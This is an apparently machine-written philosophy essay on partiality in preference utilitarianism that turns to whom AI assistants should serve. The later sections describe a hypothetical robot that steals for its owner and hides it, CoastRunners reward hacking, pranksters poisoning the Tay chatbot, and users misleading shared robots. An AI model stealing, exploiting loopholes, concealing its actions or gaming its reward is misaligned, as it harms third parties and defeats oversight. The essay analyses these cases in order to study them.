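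Smith (2010) thinks the objection is best understood as a charge that consequentialism defeats itself. If many people acted to maximise impartial value, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would be worse off. Two-level utilitarians can accept this prediction. They would conclude that we should not live that way, and point out that we reach this conclusion by judging the result by an impartial standard.

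### Giving one's own child extra weight

A more direct solution is to put the word "my" into the formula. Agent-relative consequentialism still tells each person to bring about the best results, but it lets each of them rank results differently. If *m*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, then *i* should choose the act with the largest total:

Wᵢ(*a*) = *m*ᵢ₁*u*₁(*a*) + *m*ᵢ₂*u*₂(*a*) + … + *m*ᵢₙ*u*ₙ(*a*)

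Suppose that everybody has a weight of 1 except one's own child, who has a weight of 1.5. The stranger's mother is called Carmen.

| Who is judging | Bloggs's child gets the money | The stranger gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Bloggs | 10 × 1.5 = 15 | 12 |
| Carmen | 10 | 12 × 1.5 = 18 |
| A passer-by | 10 | 12 |

Bloggs should now help his child, and the passer-by still has no reason to agree with him. Counting Bloggs's preference couldn't produce this difference between them. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it depends on who has it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Peter and Paul could each buy Mary a dinner, and her enjoyment gives them the same reason to do it. If Peter is her friend, he has a second reason that Paul lacks.

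Giving extra weight to the preferences of family and friends means giving up impartiality. Harsanyi's theorem allows unequal weights, and Bloggs rejects the further premise that would rule them out. He thinks it matters who gets the larger share, but he doesn't claim that his child's preferences are stronger or better informed. A theory that incorporates his view may still be attractive, but it no longer gives everyone's preferences equal weight, so it isn't utilitarian in the sense that Harsanyi or Hare intended.

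Some consequentialists try to keep a single ranking by treating it as valuable in itself that people look after those close to them. If this value is 3 for each parent, Bloggs produces 10 + 3 = 13 by helping his child, which is more than 12. But if he could use the money to help two other parents look after their own children, the value would count twice, and he might have to neglect his own child to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this objection, which seems decisive. A preference utilitarian would have a further problem, because the extra 3 has to come from somebody's preference.

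The size of the weight is also hard to choose. If we count each life saved as 1, a weight of 1.5 would require Bloggs to let his own child die to save two others, which is much less partiality than most parents want. The weight has to be above 5 to let him save his own child rather than five others. But then he may give his child a benefit of 10 when a stranger would have gained 49 from the same money, which is more partiality than many people think is decent. We could use a larger weight when lives are at stake, but then we need to explain why the weight should increase with the stakes.

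*The Special Obligations Objection* uses this kind of difficulty to argue for utilitarianism. It would be absurd to save one's own child rather than a billion others. Anyone more moderate has to draw a line somewhere, and no particular number seems special. Only someone who always saves her own child or someone who counts all lives equally can avoid an arbitrary line. This is less damaging than it sounds, because we also can't say exactly how much pain makes a holiday not worth having, even though some amounts do and some don't. Utilitarians who encourage partiality for its good effects have a rule for finding the number, which is to pick whichever one produces the most well-being, but they don't know what that number is either.

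Parfit's Parent's Dilemma is a stronger objection. Suppose Carmen also has $100. Each parent can spend the money to give their own child 10 or the other's child 12, and they can't talk to each other. Whatever Carmen does, Bloggs does better by his own standards if he helps his own child, since 15 is more than 12. Carmen reasons in the same way. So if both parents succeed in acting partially, each child gets 10, when each could have had 12 if neither parent had been partial.

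A defender of partiality can add that parents shouldn't favour their own children when everyone's children would do better if no parent did. *The Special Obligations Objection* says this exception may look ad hoc if partiality is basic to ethics, but is what we would expect if partiality is only a useful practice. Perhaps, but Bloggs could accept the exception for his child's sake, because he wants the child to have 12 and can get it by cooperating with Carmen, provided he can trust her. The objection is hardest to answer when he can't trust her, because his theory then requires him to do what makes everyone's child worse off if everyone does it.

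### What could justify the extra weight

So far we have used the 1.5 only to measure how much Bloggs favours his child, and have not explained why he should. Um calls this the puzzle of partiality: if everyone is equally valuable, why does a close relationship permit or even require us to treat someone better than others?

Williams's answer was that some commitments, which he called ground projects, make us who we are. Being a father may be part of Bloggs's identity in a way that helping strangers isn't, and this explains why the passer-by doesn't share his reason. This view should appeal to a preference utilitarian, because ground projects resemble the central aims that some philosophers use to decide which preferences bear on a person's own good. But it doesn't explain duties well. If Bloggs got bored with fatherhood and took up sailing, he would still have to look after his child. The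 philosopher Simon Keller, whose arguments Um discusses, points out that investing in a project, however heavily, can't morally bind you to it. The view also makes Bloggs sound rather self-absorbed, as if he helped his child for the sake of his own life story.

In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Venkatesh defends utilitarianism against Williams by stressing how closely people are connected. He says that any project depends on countless other people, most of whom we never meet. Bloggs's child eats food that strangers grew and takes medicine that strangers tested. This makes it harder for Bloggs to say that strangers have nothing to do with his commitment to his child, though it doesn't cancel that commitment.

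Keller himself thinks the individual is what matters. He imagines you on the lower level of a pier with a life preserver, while someone above you calls down that somebody is drowning, then that it's a good friend of yours, then that it's Donald. According to Keller, your motive is fully formed only when you learn that it's Donald, and further details, such as whether he is breathing in water through his nose or his mouth, add nothing. On this view, your reason for helping is Donald's own value. The friendship isn't itself a reason, but it enables his value to give you a reason that others lack.

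Keller is right that people usually think about their friends rather than about friendship. But Um objects that the value of a friend, Donald, is a reason to treat him well, not to treat him better than others. If Donald is drowning, that is already enough reason to throw him the life preserver, so a test of partiality needs a second person in the water. If someone then asked why you saved Donald first, you couldn't just say that he is valuable, since the other person is too. You would have to say that he is your friend, which makes the friendship look like a reason after all.

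On the relationships view, special relationships have value in themselves, and this value gives the people in them reason to favour one another. This view explains duties better than the projects view does, because a relationship belongs to both people and one of them can't cancel its claims by losing interest. Um finds it odd, though, to attribute intrinsic value to relationships, even if we leave out the bad ones. And if fatherhood is so valuable, it's not clear why Bloggs should care for his own child rather than support fatherhood wherever that takes the fewest resources. Some philosophers, including Diane Jeske and T. M. Scanlon, therefore treat the fact that someone is my friend as a reason that needs no further explanation. Um instead appeals to the activities that friends and relatives share, through which they create special values and pass them on to each other.

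Brogaard limits special duties to loving relationships. In her view, two adults have a loving relationship if each has a substantial desire to promote the other's interests and respect the other's core values. One of her arguments concerns Xander, who has two identical cars. He promises to lend one to his wife and one to the contractor renovating his home, but then a thief takes one. The wife and the contractor have equally important meetings in opposite directions. Xander can excuse himself to the contractor by saying that he promised his wife the remaining car, but he couldn't use his promise to the contractor as an excuse to his wife. Brogaard concludes that the marriage must explain the difference.

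Most people will share her judgment that Xander has to give his wife the car. But it's hard to keep everything else equal between a wife and a contractor. His wife has probably arranged more of her life around being able to rely on him, and she will feel a broken promise more deeply. A utilitarian could give her promise priority for those reasons. If we stipulate that she relies on him no more than the contractor does and would mind no more, it becomes less obvious that Xander has to give her the car.

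Brogaard's limit should appeal to anyone who starts from preferences, because it ties special duties to what people want for each other. It leaves parents' duties less clear. A baby can't respect anybody's core values, and a father who has never loved his child surely can't use that as an excuse. We could say that he has an ordinary duty to care for a child who depends on him, which is close to Goodin's view. If so, at least one of the strongest special duties we recognise doesn't come from love.

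### The people left outside

Partiality within a relationship usually disadvantages somebody outside it. Lange illustrates what he calls the distributive objection with a society of three people, A, B and C, who owe each other the same general duties. Then A and B become close. Suppose A can give either 10 units to B or 12 to C. Before the friendship, C would have got the 12. If A now gives B a weight of 1.5, B gets the 10. C has lost 12 units because A and B became friends, and they already had the pleasure of each other's company.

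C can make friends too, which is part of the answer. If everyone belongs to some circle and the circles have roughly the same resources, C may gain from his own friends' partiality what he loses from other people's. But rich people's friends and children tend to be rich, so partiality keeps help among those who need it least. People without families lose most, and they may not have chosen to be alone. Goodin's view handles this better than a fixed weight does, because it gives everyone a duty to help those whom the division of labour leaves without help.

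Outsiders may lose more than money when someone favours a friend. Brogaard retells the plot of the film *Death in Brunswick*, which the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett had used to argue that friendship can conflict with morality. Carl accidentally stabs a man called Mustapha and begs his best friend, Dave, not to call the police. Dave hides the body in someone else's grave, and both men tell Mustapha's wife and son that they have no idea what happened. Brogaard rightly says that Dave hasn't failed as a friend, but Mustapha's family will never find out how he died or where his body is. Their preference for knowing would surely outweigh Carl's preference for staying out of prison. Brogaard can accept this, since she allows that Dave's duty to the family may outweigh his duty to Carl.

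Lange sets out another objection, this time on behalf of the people who have special duties rather than those left out. A grown woman may have to make large sacrifices for her parents, though she never chose to be their daughter. We could reply that she has made a kind of implicit promise, that her position resembles a promise in some important way, or that people have some duties they never agreed to. The objection doesn't apply to a mere *permission* to favour one's parents, because nobody has to use it. C's complaint still applies, because C loses the 12 whether A had to help B or chose to.

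*The Special Obligations Objection* also warns that people have used partiality to defend discrimination by race, sex and religion. Evolution and social pressure would have given us strong feelings in favour of our own group whether or not those feelings were justified, so we shouldn't trust them too much. This is persuasive about compatriots and people who look like us, but less so about Bloggs. He and his child have a shared history and the child depends on him, whereas the white residents in the last section who favoured each other might never have met. Even if evolution explains why parents love their children, that shows at most that the strength of our feeling isn't good evidence that partiality belongs at the foundation of morality, not that the love is a mistake.

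### Whether a parent's love survives full information

Preference utilitarians who use idealised preferences can't decide how to count a parent's preference for her own child until they know whether she would still have it if she were fully informed and could vividly imagine everyone's life.

Godwin believed that people who saw the facts clearly would not be partial. He argued that two men can't both be right to prefer their own benefactors, because one benefactor can't be both better and worse than the other. This assumes that to prefer someone is to rate him more highly. But Anna can know that her son Leo is stubborn, and that the stranger is kinder and has more to gain, and still want Leo to have the money. Correcting her beliefs would remove her partiality only if it rested on a mistake, such as thinking that Leo needed the money more. So parents would probably keep most of their partiality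 if their preferences were informed.

Vivid imagination might change more. Suppose Anna counts Leo's gain double, so that he wins by 8 to 6. If she came to know the stranger's life from the inside, she might start to care about him too. If the weight she gives his gain rose from 1 to 1.5, the stranger would win by 9 to 8. But it might not rise at all. People who know two families equally well still love their own, and part of what Anna loves in Leo is their past together, which she won't share with the stranger however much she learns about him. Brandt's test doesn't settle the question either, since nobody has applied it to a parent's love.

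Philosophers have no agreed answer. The closest debate is about whether we can rationally criticise what a person wants for its own sake, and not only what they want as a means to something else. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) gives up the answer he defended in an earlier book and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Even if he succeeds, it will remain unsettled whether a mother's partiality is among the wants we can rationally criticise. Some parents' partiality might also survive such criticism while others' would not, depending on what the parents were like to begin with.

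If this partiality survives idealisation, idealising people's preferences won't settle disputes between families. Anna's idealised self would favour Leo by 8 to 6. The stranger's mother, if she gives her own son the same weight of 2, would favour him by 12 to 4. They would disagree even though both know everything and neither has made a mistake. We would still have to decide whether to count their preferences for their sons and how to weigh them.

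If partiality doesn't survive, the two mothers' ideal selves agree that the stranger should have the money, by 6 to 4, which would make the sum much easier. But Anna could reasonably ask why she should defer to a woman who doesn't love her son more than anybody else's. Rosati's worry about advisers who no longer care about the same things is strongest here, because the partiality Anna's ideal self has lost is central to Anna's life. Leo might object too, since many people want their parents to love them in particular and might still want this after any amount of reflection.

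The advice model, on which the ideal self chooses for the actual person's situation, makes this a little less stark. An adviser who cared about everyone equally might see that Anna and Leo would both be miserable if Anna tried to do the same, and so want her to go on loving him most. But the adviser could still want her to spend the $5,000 on the stranger's operation.

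## Deciding whom an artificial assistant should serve

Anna favours Leo because she is his mother. If she let a machine manage her $5,000, it would have an owner but no history with Leo or the stranger. In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks how much an owner should matter, using the example of Robbie, a household robot owned by a woman called Harriet. He describes two wrong answers.

### A thief or an absentee

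If Robbie pays attention only to Harriet's preferences and she doesn't care about other people, he may steal from online bank accounts to make her richer. Russell thinks that holding her strictly liable for Robbie's actions wouldn't help, because Robbie would make sure nobody detected them. Even if we could prevent crimes, he would find legal ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense, such as jumping queues. Humans mostly don't exploit such loopholes, either because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because they aren't clever enough to find the loopholes. Robbie might be clever enough to find them without understanding the principles.

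Now suppose Robbie counts everyone equally. Harriet comes home very hungry after missing lunch and asks for dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, so he is leaving and she should cook for herself. A preference utilitarian can hardly fault his reasoning. Russell objects that nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and the people in Somalia would be no better off. This is a good objection to selling impartial robots to households, though an aid charity might want one, and it doesn't show that Robbie made the wrong choice.

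Russell suggests giving Robbie some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for him. The simplest way is to multiply her gains by a weight *w* and give everyone else's a weight of 1. Suppose that stealing would benefit Harriet by 10 and harm a stranger by 12. Suppose also that dinner is worth 1 to Harriet, while Robbie's help is worth 1,000 to someone in Somalia.

| Harriet's weight | Value of stealing | Value of dinner | Value of aid | What Robbie does |
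|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 1 | 1,000 | Doesn't steal, and leaves for Somalia |
| 1.5 | 15 − 12 = 3 | 1.5 | 1,000 | Steals, and leaves for Somalia |
| 1,001 | 10,010 − 12 = 9,998 | 1,001 | 1,000 | Steals, and cooks dinner |

If Robbie gives Harriet's preferences 1.5 times the weight of a stranger's, he will steal for her but still won't stay at home to cook. He stays at home only if the weight is above 1,000, but he will then steal whenever strangers lose less than about a thousand times what Harriet gains. Preventing the theft in this example requires a weight below 1.2, so no single weight can both keep him at home and stop him from stealing. Tying the weight to the robot's price makes things worse, because the richest owners would then have the robots most willing to harm other people.

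In the Overcoming Bias review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson says Russell seems not to notice that any extra weight on Harriet could lead her robot Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. But Hanson isn't very worried, because he expects almost everyone to have a robot. He thinks the other robots would watch for violations and work together to discourage them, so clever robot servants would cause no more cheating than clever human ones.

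This works only if the other robots catch Robbie often enough. Suppose Harriet gains 10 if he gets away with a theft and loses 30 if he doesn't. If they catch him half the time, she can expect to lose 10, so even a completely loyal Robbie won't steal. If they catch him one time in ten, she can expect to gain 6, and he will. She breaks even if they catch him one time in four. Hanson's reply is therefore reasonable for harms that are easy to see and have an obvious victim, but less reassuring for people who can't afford a robot, or for harms that cost thousands of people a few cents each.

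In the comments on the review, one writer claims that a negative weight on harming others is the same as a large positive weight on helping them. Another replies that a machine could treat changes for the worse differently from changes for the better, as long as it had some idea of the status quo. The second writer is right. We could give Harriet a weight of 1,001, strangers' gains a weight of 1 and strangers' losses a weight of 1,000. Robbie would stay to cook, and he wouldn't steal, because the stranger's weighted loss of 12,000 is more than Harriet's weighted gain of 10,010. But if the theft were worth 13 to Harriet instead of 10, he would steal. We would also have to decide what the status quo is. If Robbie has taken soup to a neighbour every week and then stops, it isn't obvious whether he has harmed the neighbour or merely stopped helping.

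### Limits, payments and roles

We could instead forbid Robbie to do certain things to other people, however much Harriet would gain, and let him serve her in every other way. He then wouldn't steal, but he could stay at home and cook dinner, because that breaks no rule. This is close to what we expect of a human employee.

But we can't forbid everything that leaves somebody worse off. If Robbie buys the last loaf, another customer goes without. We have to say which losses count as wrongs, and the law is only a partial guide, since the loopholes that worry Russell are legal. Absolute limits can also give bad results in emergencies. If Harriet is trapped in a fire and Robbie can reach her only by breaking a neighbour's window, he should break it. If we allow exceptions when enough is at stake, we need numbers again, though not necessarily the ones that decide whether he cooks.

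Limits on harm don't help the people in Somalia. Russell also suggests that society may have to compensate Harriet if it wants Robbie to help other people. Suppose a charity offers her a restaurant meal worth 2 in exchange for his evening. She gains 1 by accepting, and somebody in Somalia gains 1,000. Robbie can then go while remaining loyal to her. The people who need him usually can't pay, so taxpayers or donors would have to.

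Russell adds that robots would probably coordinate so that they didn't all arrive in Somalia at once. This also weakens the original problem, because if each extra robot does less good than the one before, even impartial robots will stop leaving home once the next one would do more good by cooking dinner there. That might happen fairly soon if there were billions of robots, but if there were only a few thousand, Harriet would be without hers for a long time.

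However, payment is a bad way to prevent harm. If we had to pay Harriet to stop Robbie from stealing, every owner would have a reason to threaten theft.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose a more general solution, in which an artificial assistant follows the standards appropriate to its role, as a good human assistant does, rather than maximising the satisfaction of anyone's preferences. It promotes its user's interests in a "circumscribed" way, without harming or endangering others. It might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and might refuse a request to do direct harm.

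They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. Harriet and a stranger may never agree on how to compare her dinner with his medicine, but they can probably agree that household robots shouldn't steal. Norms can also give some people a veto. For example, most users might enjoy a machine that copies stories from copyrighted books, but the copyright holders could reasonably reject it.

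Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that impartially benevolent AI is politically infeasible, for reasons that go beyond Russell's point about buyers. Every developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has incentives not to. Even a company with a social mission has to raise money and obey the laws of its own country. If somebody did build one machine to satisfy all of humanity's preferences, its makers would have enormous power, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect it would reflect the makers' values.

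The role-based view sensibly implies that Robbie may stay in the kitchen and cook, whatever is happening in Somalia, but may not rob the neighbours. A preference utilitarian could accept this view for the same reason that Hare accepts everyday principles, if robots satisfy more preferences by following such norms than by each calculating which action would satisfy the most. But the norms depend heavily on who negotiates them, and people in Somalia are unlikely to be present when manufacturers and customers decide what a household robot owes to outsiders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where nobody has reached an actual agreement, we can ask what people would agree to. That might protect people in Somalia better, though they might insist on a norm that sends Robbie abroad more often than Harriet would like.

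Limits, payments and roles work quite well together. Limits stop Robbie from harming outsiders, payments let him help them without the owner bearing the cost, and a role defines what he should do the rest of the time.

### A machine that has to find out what its owner wants

So far we have assumed that Robbie knows what Harriet wants. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes assistance games, which drop this assumption. An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who share one payoff. The robot's only job is to maximize that payoff, but the human knows how much each outcome is worth to her and the robot doesn't. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and revises these probabilities as it watches her.

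A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose Robbie thinks a holiday has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to Harriet and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If he books it without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If he asks first and she knows what she wants, she will accept only in the good case, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. For a similar reason, an unsure robot has an incentive to let its owner switch it off.

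It also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. The robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar.

Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth $1.02. But the robot would conclude from this that she much prefers staples and make 90 more, bringing the total to $46.92. If she made one of each instead, worth $1.00, the robot would conclude that she likes them about equally and make 50 more of each, bringing the total to $51.00. She would give up two cents to show the robot what she wants and gain more than four dollars.

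An employer and an employee have a similar problem, but the employee has interests of his own, so the employer must offer incentives. Russell points out that the robot has no interests of its own. When there is only one human, neither the human nor the robot gains by misleading the other.

### Two owners and one thermostat

A robot with several principals still has no interests of its own, but the principals' interests can conflict. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people, works out what each of them wants, and then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person wants to maximise only their own payoff, so they have a reason to mislead the robot.

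Suppose Alice likes a room at 18 degrees and Bob likes it at 22. Each sets the thermostat for a while, and the robot then chooses the average of their settings. If both are honest, it chooses 20. But if Bob sets the thermostat to 26, it chooses 22, which is what he wants. Alice can respond by setting it lower. If the dial runs from 15 to 30, she will end up at 15 and Bob at 29. The robot will still choose 22, because the dial has more room at Bob's end.

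A cleverer rule won't remove the problem entirely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved, roughly, that people can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences under any method of collective choice, unless one person decides or only two outcomes are possible. Adding chance doesn't help much, because the only methods that never reward misrepresentation are then lotteries over methods of those two unattractive kinds. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities but doesn't provide a way to get people to report them truthfully.

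Fickinger and colleagues show that for one common way of learning from demonstrations, a computer can quickly calculate the best misleading demonstration, so lying well may not be too difficult. In an earlier version of the work, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated a person who shares a robot with somebody else. She did best by being honest when she had one partner, but did better by misleading the robot when she had another.

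A real example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from the people who wrote to it. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They used extreme messages, much as Bob uses an extreme temperature, and writing them took almost no effort.

Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose learning from situations in which people bear the consequences of what they demonstrate. In these arrangements, which they call collegial, the humans first do some real work and keep what they get from it, and the robot learns their preferences by watching. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay's users would have been more careful if it had learned from their work accounts.

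Suppose Bob has to live alone at the temperature he demonstrates on the thermostat, and loses 1 unit of utility a day for each degree above or below 22. If he pretends to want 26, he loses 4 units a day during the demonstration. Once the robot is in charge, he is 2 units a day better off than if he had been honest. If the two periods are equally long, he does better by being honest. But if he demonstrates for a week and the robot then runs the heating for a year, he loses 28 units by lying and gains 730.

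Fickinger and colleagues' proof has the same weakness. If the reward for each step of the task is a whole number between 0 and *M*, everyone has a reason to be honest as long as they care more than *M* times as much about the direct results of their own work as about what the robot does afterwards. With rewards of up to 10, they would have to care more than ten times as much. People buy robots to do most of the work, so this will rarely be true. Weaker incentives still help. When three people vote on three options, a third of the possible preferences give a voter some reason to vote strategically. That share falls to a ninth if voters care as much about the direct results of their own choice as about the outcome of the vote.

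Even if people are honest, a robot that learns only each person's favourite option can miss the one with the highest total value. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Alice and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Bob. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither of them would ever demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot should let people take turns choosing, and carry out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. Impatient people will then choose their favourite first, their second favourite next, and so on, revealing their whole ranking. The robot still doesn't learn how strong the preferences are, so it can't guarantee the highest total. In the worst case, the gap between the best total and the one it achieves grows a little faster than the square root of the number of options.

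All this assumes that people can demonstrate what they want. A baby or a bedridden grandfather can't do much work for the robot to watch, but may have more at stake than anyone else in the house.

### How two developers rank principals

A company that sells an assistant to millions of people has to decide in advance whose instructions come first. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users. It asks Claude to trust them in roughly that order, but the order isn't strict. For instance, an operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests.

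Everyone else is outside the ranking. If Claude reads an email that contains instructions, it should treat them as information, not orders, but still be decent to the person who wrote them. Anthropic also wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and puts many limits on Claude intervening to prevent harms it hasn't been asked to address. A few prohibitions are absolute, such as the one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

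OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. Rules from OpenAI that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's other system-level instructions, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and default guidelines that apply unless somebody changes them. OpenAI protects third parties mainly by putting limits on harm near the top of this ranking. It also tells its models not to adopt further goals of their own, including enforcing the law or morality.

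These rankings are about authority, not the weight *w* that we gave to Harriet's gains. Anthropic ranks itself first, but it asks Claude not to give Anthropic's interests special weight when advising people, except for harms to the company that Claude's own behaviour might cause. Neither company tells its models to count a user's gain at 1.5 or 1,001 times a stranger's. Both combine service to the user with limits on harm, so under either document Robbie should cook dinner and leave the bank accounts alone. The documents don't show how reliably the models follow them. The companies wrote the rankings, and people outside the companies had much less say.

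### Who decides how to combine two people's wishes

Ranking principals doesn't settle what to do when two people of the same rank want different things. Suppose two friends ask an assistant to choose between two restaurants. One rates them 1 and 4 out of 10, and the other rates them 9 and 4. The first restaurant has the higher total, 10 to 8, but the less satisfied friend does better at the second, with a rating of 4 instead of 1. A utilitarian who puts both friends' ratings on a common scale would choose the first, while Rawls's approach favours the second. The assistant can choose a rule itself or ask the friends which rule they want.

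Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) do in such cases. Each case had two users and five options. Du made up the ratings for a thousand cases and took the ratings for another thousand from real people's film ratings. In 600 cases of each kind, the option with the highest total rating was different from the option with the highest minimum rating. The remaining cases were controls, in which the same option had both.

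Each model saw every case in three versions, producing 18,000 responses. In the first, the user only asked for a joint recommendation. In the second, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult them if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the third, the user authorised the model to choose a reasonable approach.

When the user said nothing about who should decide, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of the cases where the rules disagreed. When the user kept the decision, the models recommended a single option once in 3,600 responses, and almost every time they explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. When the user delegated the decision, the models always recommended a single option.

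The difference between the last two conditions is less impressive than it looks, because the user had more or less told the models what to do. It is more interesting given the controls, which show that the models were doing more than refusing to recommend anything. When both people had the same favourite, the models usually recommended it even if the user had kept the decision (GPT every time, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 82.8%). The most worrying result is that, given the ordinary request, the models nearly always settled a conflict between two people without first asking how to settle it.

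They also settled it in different ways. The table shows how often each model recommended the option with the highest total. Nearly all the other recommendations were for the option with the highest minimum.

| Model | Invented ratings, nobody assigned the decision | Invented ratings, decision delegated | Film ratings, nobody assigned the decision | Film ratings, decision delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
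| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because the models chose the right option in all 1,500 trials when Du told them which rule to use. They also lacked settled moral views. When Du repeated an identical request, GPT changed its recommendation in 8% of cases, Qwen in 10% and Claude in about 20%.

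The experiment is fairly artificial. Real friends don't usually score every restaurant, they can change their minds as they talk, and one person's 4 may not mean the same as another's. Still, if an assistant doesn't reliably pick the same rule twice when it has exact numbers on a common scale, we shouldn't expect it to be more consistent without them.

Asking the users works well for two friends choosing a restaurant, but it is harder to ask everyone affected by a widely used system. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, complain that a small number of people make many of the most important choices in developing AI. They want the public to help decide whether to build a system, what data to use and what goals to give it. They think different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and that we should set those weights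 democratically, perhaps through a council advised by experts. This would take the decision away from the developer, but somebody would still have to decide who sits on the council and how much each member's vote counts.

### Partiality under a contract

Harriet has a claim on Robbie because she bought him. Most of the reasons philosophers give for human partiality don't apply to such a tie. Williams thought our deepest commitments make us who we are, but on Russell's account Robbie has no interests of his own, so he has no life that would lose its meaning if he abandoned Harriet. Brogaard bases special duties on mutual love, and Harriet needn't care about Robbie at all. After twenty years together, their shared activities might start to matter in the way Um describes, but that can't explain why Robbie should cook for her on his first evening.

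Some of the more practical reasons do apply. Robbie knows what Harriet eats and when she gets home, so he can help her more reliably than he can help a stranger. As with Bloggs, this doesn't justify helping her when a stranger would certainly gain far more. Goodin's division of labour also applies, since if everyone had a robot, it would make sense for each robot to look after its own household. As long as many people have no robot, the same argument implies that the rest of us have a duty to help them, perhaps by lending out our robots.

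The strongest reason for Robbie to cook for Harriet is the promise made in the sale. Harriet paid for a robot that would cook, and because she was relying on the robot, she didn't buy food to prepare herself. The manufacturer made the promise, whether or not a machine can make one. This reason doesn't depend on Harriet's dinner being worth more than anybody else's. It also fits the preference utilitarian's formula better than giving her preferences extra weight, because people's plans depend on others keeping their promises, and broken plans frustrate many preferences.

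A promise to Harriet can't remove Robbie's duties to people who never agreed to it. If she hired a man to rob her neighbour, the contract wouldn't make the robbery any more acceptable. So a contract can justify Robbie in helping Harriet first, but not in harming others for her sake, the distinction a single weight couldn't make.

The promise also has exceptions for some emergencies. If a child is drowning in the pond next door, a human cook should leave the dinner to burn, and so should Robbie. Harriet would probably agree to that exception when she bought him, since she would rarely lose a meal to it and the child in danger might one day be hers. She wouldn't agree to an exception for everyone in the world who needs help more than she needs dinner, because Robbie would then always be out helping someone else.

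Anna's assistant has no reason of its own to prefer her son Leo to the stranger, but if Anna is entitled to spend her money on him, the assistant can carry out her decision, as her bank would. A hospital's assistant that had to choose between the two patients would be working for both of them, and Anna's wishes would give it no reason to put Leo first.

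## Deciding which preferences an artificial assistant should act on

An assistant that works for one person, within the limits on harming others, still has to figure out what that person wants. Suppose Leo has an assistant too and tells it to get him into the private clinic as soon as possible. The assistant could act on his words, on what he means by them, or on what he would want if he knew how little the treatment does, and each could lead to a different booking.

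### Six possible targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists six things we could try to make a machine's behaviour match. The table applies them to Leo.

| Target | What the assistant goes by | What it might do for Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | His exact words | Take the first free slot, at 3 a.m. in another city |
| Expressed intentions | What he means | Book the first slot he can reasonably get to |
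| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows | Book the clinic, because he reads about it every night and has cancelled two hospital appointments |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Show him the trial results, or book what he would choose after seeing them |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Book the hospital's drug |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as Leo or his society sees it | Ask whether someone else needs the money more |

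Following instructions literally is a poor aim for an assistant, because the result may not be what the person wanted. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his wish was granted exactly as he worded it. In Gabriel's modern example, a program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An assistant that understood Leo's intentions would avoid this kind of mistake, but people can intend foolish or cruel things, and Leo's own intention rests on a false belief.

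An assistant can learn about people's preferences from their behaviour without interrupting them. But people mostly reveal preferences about choices they often face, so Leo's habits are a poor guide to what he would want in an emergency. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, want to control or hurt others, and, like Rosa, can learn to want little because they have little. Relying on informed preferences corrects some of these faults, but a fully informed person can still be cruel.

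Gabriel thinks interests do better here. People disagree less about what makes a life go well than about which aims are rational, and most accept that health, shelter, education and relationships matter. But stealing may be in my interest even though I'm not entitled to steal. He therefore prefers the last target, values, mainly because moral principles can combine the others. For example, the assistant might act on the principle that it should follow Leo's directions unless this would harm somebody else. Gabriel thinks we should look for a fair way to choose these principles rather than for the one true moral theory.

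For a preference utilitarian, these six options are not all answers to the same question. Revealed and informed preferences are two versions of what we should satisfy under the theory, while interests replace preferences with another standard. Preference utilitarianism is also one set of values that a machine could follow.

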